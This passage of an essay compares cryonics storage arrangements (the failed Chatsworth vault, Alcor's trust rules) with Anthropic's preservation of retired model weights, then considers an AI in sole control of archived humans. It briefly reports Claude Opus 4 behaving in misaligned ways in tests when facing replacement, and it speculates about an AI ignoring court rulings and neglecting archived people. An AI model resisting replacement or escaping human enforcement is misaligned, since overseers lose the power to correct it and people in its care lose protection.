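|---|---|---|---|
| Louis Nisco's | 4 | Relatives stopped paying | By about the end of 1971 |
| Steven Mandell's | 3 | The capsule failed and ran out of liquid nitrogen | By about mid-1974 |
| An upright capsule | 2 | Nelson's operation came to an end | April 1979 |

Nisco's capsule held only him until Nelson and a mortician, Joseph Klockgether, had it cut open and spent most of a night fitting three more bodies inside. Nelson later told a court that he kept the capsule going for a year and a half after the relatives stopped paying. Perry concludes that Nelson then quietly let the four people thaw.

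Nisco and Mandell had both ended up with Nelson because he charged less than other keepers. Relatives could easily compare prices, but it was much harder for them to find out how often anyone checked a capsule underground.

The lawsuit began with a family who had paid Nelson to take their mother, although she never reached the vault. Relatives of people who had been in the vault joined later. In 1981, after a five-week trial, the court found Nelson liable for fraud and both men liable for intentionally causing emotional distress. It awarded the relatives $928,594, which the newsletter Cryonics (1981) broke down as $485,000 in punitive damages, $410,000 for emotional distress and $33,594 for money the relatives had spent.

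Klockgether's insurance paid his share of $400,000. Nelson, who had no insurance and little wealth, used procedural irregularities to negotiate his way out of the rest and paid only about $18,000 in legal fees. The people in the vault were legally dead and received nothing, and by then no court order could have saved them.

Another organization, the Cryonics Society of New York, avoided this kind of lawsuit by handing bodies over, usually to relatives, before they were thawed, so the risk of being sued didn't keep anyone frozen.

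Some families did much better than others. James Bedford, frozen in 1967, is the only early patient still in storage, because his son looked after him in a series of places for about two decades and then transferred him to the Alcor Life Extension Foundation. But Paul Hurst's son stopped paying after moving to Australia. Nicholas DeBlasio tended his wife's capsule in New Jersey for years, but it failed repeatedly, her body decomposed, and she was buried in 1980.

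Perry concludes that only people who have arranged to be frozen themselves should look after frozen patients. He says such people will fight hard even for someone they barely knew. Most of the relatives who paid for early patients had made no such arrangements. Samuel Berkowitz's family began to lose interest in paying to keep him frozen, turned down an offer to store his head for free, and buried him.

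### Paying in advance

Alcor says periodic payments from relatives "simply did not work". It now requires the full amount within days of a member's legal death, usually from life insurance, and puts much of it into a fund whose investment income pays for storage. As a made-up example, if storage costs $2,000 a year and the fund earns 2% after inflation, $100,000 will pay for it indefinitely.

An older Alcor fee schedule set the minimum for a whole body at $200,000, of which $115,000 went to patient care. The forum post *A Mathematical Model of Alcor’s Economic Survival* gives later minimums of $220,000 for a body and $80,000 for a head.

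Prepayment removes the need to rely on relatives, but the amount can prove too small. Alcor periodically raises its minimum because of inflation, and some members' funding falls behind. Alcor's *Cryopreservation funding and inflation* projected nine cases in 2011, seven of them underfunded by a total of $380,000.

### Trustees who expect to be frozen

By late 1991, Alcor's fund for patient care held nearly $1 million. Its board worried that somebody suing Alcor might take the money, or that Alcor might be tempted to spend it when funds were tight. The board decided to move the fund into a separate trust, which took almost eight years to set up. One difficulty was that frozen people have no legal existence, so they couldn't be the trust's beneficiaries. Alcor became the beneficiary on their behalf.

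The trust agreement, which Alcor (1997) made irrevocable in 1999, puts five trustees in charge of the money:

- All five must have arranged for Alcor to freeze them. At least three must also have a relative, a partner or someone similarly close in storage there, although Alcor can make temporary exceptions.
- They receive no salary and can't work for Alcor.
- Alcor's board elects them, but only one of them can sit on that board. It can remove a trustee early only by a unanimous vote.
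- Alcor has to submit its storage expenses to the trustees, who can refuse to pay.
- Arbitrators settle disputes between the trustees and Alcor, and courts can enforce their rulings.
- The trustees and Alcor's board can amend the agreement if they all agree, but they can't change its ultimate purpose, which is to care for patients until somebody can revive them.

These rules give the people in charge a personal reason to keep the system working. They also let Alcor and the trustees check each other, though neither answers to the patients.

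A court has ended a person's cryonic storage because she had not wanted it. Perry describes a woman whom Alcor froze in 1990. Her will, discovered later, said she didn't want to be frozen. Her husband argued that she had revoked the will, but he lost, and she was buried under a court order in 1994.

### What Alcor promises about revival

In its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership*, Alcor says it can't guarantee that it will maintain someone's remains until revival, and it doesn't claim that it will ever be able to revive anyone. It can amend its agreement with a member on 30 days' notice. If it decides that it can no longer store someone, it will return the remains to relatives or arrange a burial or cremation.

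The trust agreement is more definite. It gives Alcor the duty to revive people once that becomes possible, and to prepare them for life in a future society. The trust must then spend whatever is necessary, but only once Alcor judges revival feasible, and only if the spending doesn't endanger the people still in storage.

Storage also takes priority over research into revival. The trustees don't have to fund research, and they may do so only from investment income above 130% of the year's storage expenses. For example, if storage cost $500,000 and the investments earned $700,000, they could spend only the $50,000 above $650,000 on research.

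This is a sensible order of priorities, but it would allow an archive to last for centuries without anyone being revived. The agreement sets no date for revival, so patients depend on Alcor to recognize when the time has come, and an AI with the same discretion could keep waiting.

Other organizations are similarly cautious. The American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation* describes revival as a hope, and Tomorrow's *Biostasis Contract Example* mentions research into a "possible restoration". Nobody knows how to revive a frozen human, so a firm promise would be dishonest. An AI that had learned how to do it couldn't give that reason for not promising revival.

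### Why a cryonics organization might revive people

Alcor's *FAQ* asks why the trustees would want to revive patients when they could keep the money instead. Besides the trustees' own relatives in storage, it gives several reasons:

- Revival may eventually be cheaper than storage. In the earlier example, storing one person ties up $100,000, so reviving her for less would free money for others.
- The first revivals would show that cryonics works, which would improve the trustees' own chances.
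- The public would then see frozen people as patients, and needless delay could lead to lawsuits or even prosecution for unlawful imprisonment.
- Cryonicists would enjoy saying "We told you so!"

Members can also set aside money for their own revival in a trust, separate from the money that pays for storage. Alcor's *Asset Preservation Trust* is a template for people with at least $500,000 to put in. People with less can use Alcor's *Multi-Investor Future Income Trust*, which accepts $25,000 and makes no payments while the member is frozen.

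The model trust lets a member leave Alcor a percentage of the money if it revives her. Alcor says a larger share would encourage it to act sooner but might tempt it to try risky methods.

I doubt that paying Alcor a percentage of a member's trust would speed up revival much. Suppose a trust holds $1 million, grows by 5% a year and pays Alcor 10% on revival. If Alcor revives the member now, it receives $100,000, which would grow to $105,000 in a year if invested at the same rate. If it waits a year, it receives $105,000. The payment makes revival worthwhile but gives Alcor no reason to hurry, unless it needs the money soon or might lose the chance to earn it. A fixed sum would work better, because Alcor would lose a year's investment income for every year it delayed.

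Some members have trusts that are worse for encouraging revival, because they pay Alcor between 1% and 5% of their value a year and offer no other incentive. At 2%, a $1 million trust would pay Alcor $20,000 for every year the member stayed frozen.

Someone also has to decide whether a revival has happened. Bloomberg Government's *Rich People Freeze Themselves, and Fortunes, for Future Revival* describes one kind of trust in which the revived person is the only beneficiary and a "trust protector" decides. Peggy Hoyt, an estate planner in Florida, asks clients to define revival for themselves. She often arranges for relatives or the cryonics facility to receive money in the meantime, so that the trust has a current beneficiary. This may make the trust more secure, but it also gives those beneficiaries something to lose if the client is revived.

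Mother Jones' *These Billionaires Want to Disrupt Death* notes that cryonics trusts have yet to be tested in court. Even a well-written trust may therefore be weaker than its members expect.

### Retired AI models

A retired AI model should be much easier to bring back than a frozen person, because its keeper already knows how to run it. The keeper mainly needs to store the model's *weights*, the numbers it learned during training. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* defines a retired model as one that is no longer available, so requests to it fail. Anthropic has usually started to phase out its models about a year after release, according to its *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations*.

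Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025) promises to preserve the weights of all publicly released models and, from then on, of all models the company uses significantly for internal work. The company will keep them for at least as long as it exists.

Anthropic says that keeping the weights of retired models preserves its ability to make them available again, but it doesn't promise to do so. It calls its commitment to keep the weights a "small and low-cost first step". The cost of running old models for the public, by contrast, rises roughly in proportion to the number of models offered.

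Anthropic also interviews models when it retires them and stores their answers, including any preferences about future models, but it doesn't promise to act on those preferences. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had become attached to particular models. The company then wrote a procedure and published a support page.

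Anthropic gives four reasons for concern about retiring models. Some users value particular models, researchers can still learn from old ones, and the models might have morally relevant experiences or preferences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason. The fourth is safety, because in tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 behaved in misaligned ways when it faced replacement and had no better way to object. A promise to preserve models might make later ones less likely to resist replacement.

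That safety reason is partly about models still in use, and it applies only while Anthropic has new models to reassure. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* describes the line between philosophical caution and marketing as blurry, and a marketing motive would also depend on having customers to impress. A secure AI that had archived everyone would have neither incentive.

### The model that stayed available

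Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026. In February, the company announced in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that paying users of its website could still talk to the model and that developers could apply for access. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter for weekly essays, because the model had asked for somewhere to share its thoughts.

Anthropic says it kept Opus 3 available after retirement, so this wasn't strictly a revival from storage. The company chose Opus 3 because researchers found it interesting and many users, including some Anthropic staff, loved its character. It did not commit to doing the same for every model.

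Anthropic brought back Claude Fable 5 in the summer of 2026, but that was a current model. It had suspended Fable 5 after the United States imposed export controls on 12 June. Financial Express' *Fable 5 is back* reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June and that Anthropic then restored access worldwide, with new safeguards. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to restore it, since customers were paying for access to its models. Whoever keeps a retired model usually has much less reason to bring it back.

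A commenter on *Anthropic Commits to Model Weight Preservation* suggested promising to restart old models from time to time. Another replied that this would have most of the costs of running them continuously and few of the benefits. The first commenter thought the cost would be negligible, since most of the computing goes to serving millions of users, but higher if the old software were hard to set up again. An archive of uploads could also be hard to restart if its keeper preserved the data but lost the software to run it.

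It's also unclear whether storing weights preserves anyone. *Model weight preservation* argues that storing them could be harmful in some circumstances and may not help any morally important being associated with a model to survive. If what mattered were a single conversation, for example, the weights alone wouldn't contain it. Anthropic is uncertain whether its models have any moral status.

### What an AI in sole control would lack

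The archives differ in how they pay for storage and who can enforce it, but none of them has a date for revival.

| | Chatsworth | Alcor | Anthropic's retired models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money for storage | Instalments from relatives | A prepaid trust fund | No separate fund announced |
| Money for revival | None set aside | The same fund, plus some members' own trusts | No separate fund announced |
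| Who can enforce the promise | Relatives could sue | Alcor and the trustees, through arbitration and the courts | No outside enforcer named |
| Date for revival | None | None | None |
| Who speaks for those in storage | Relatives | Alcor and the trustees | Anthropic, which records the models' preferences |

Alcor's prepaid fund, irrevocable trust and arbitration clause all depend on courts that can enforce their rulings, and an AI in sole control could ignore those rulings.

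Trustees who expect to be frozen themselves have a good reason to look after the freezer even if nobody can sue them. But a secure AI wouldn't expect to end up in its own archive of humans. And if it had stored everyone, no relatives would be left outside to act for them.

Most of the reasons Alcor's FAQ gives for reviving patients would disappear too. There would be no public to object to a delay and no prosecutor to treat it as imprisonment. Revival might not save resources either, because an upload would keep using the AI's computers for as long as she lived, whereas a revived Alcor patient would eventually support herself.

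Archived humans would then have only their keeper's goodwill to rely on, which has sometimes been enough. Bedford's son looked after his father's frozen body for two decades, and Anthropic kept Opus 3 available although it had promised only to store it. But both were attached to a particular person or model, and an AI's goodwill could be just as selective.

Neglect by an AI would also have a different result from neglect at Chatsworth, where people thawed when their keeper did nothing and the local press eventually reported on the ruined vault. An AI could keep fixed brains or well-protected data with far less effort, so its neglect could leave people in storage indefinitely, with no disaster to force a decision.

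These cases may be too pessimistic a guide, because Alcor doesn't know how to revive anyone and Anthropic says it can't afford to keep every old model available. A secure AI could have both the knowledge and the resources, so it might revive everyone with only the degree of goodwill that achieves little today. But Alcor's trustees want their relatives back and Anthropic says it wants to treat its models well, whereas a misaligned AI might have built its archive without caring what happens to the people in it.
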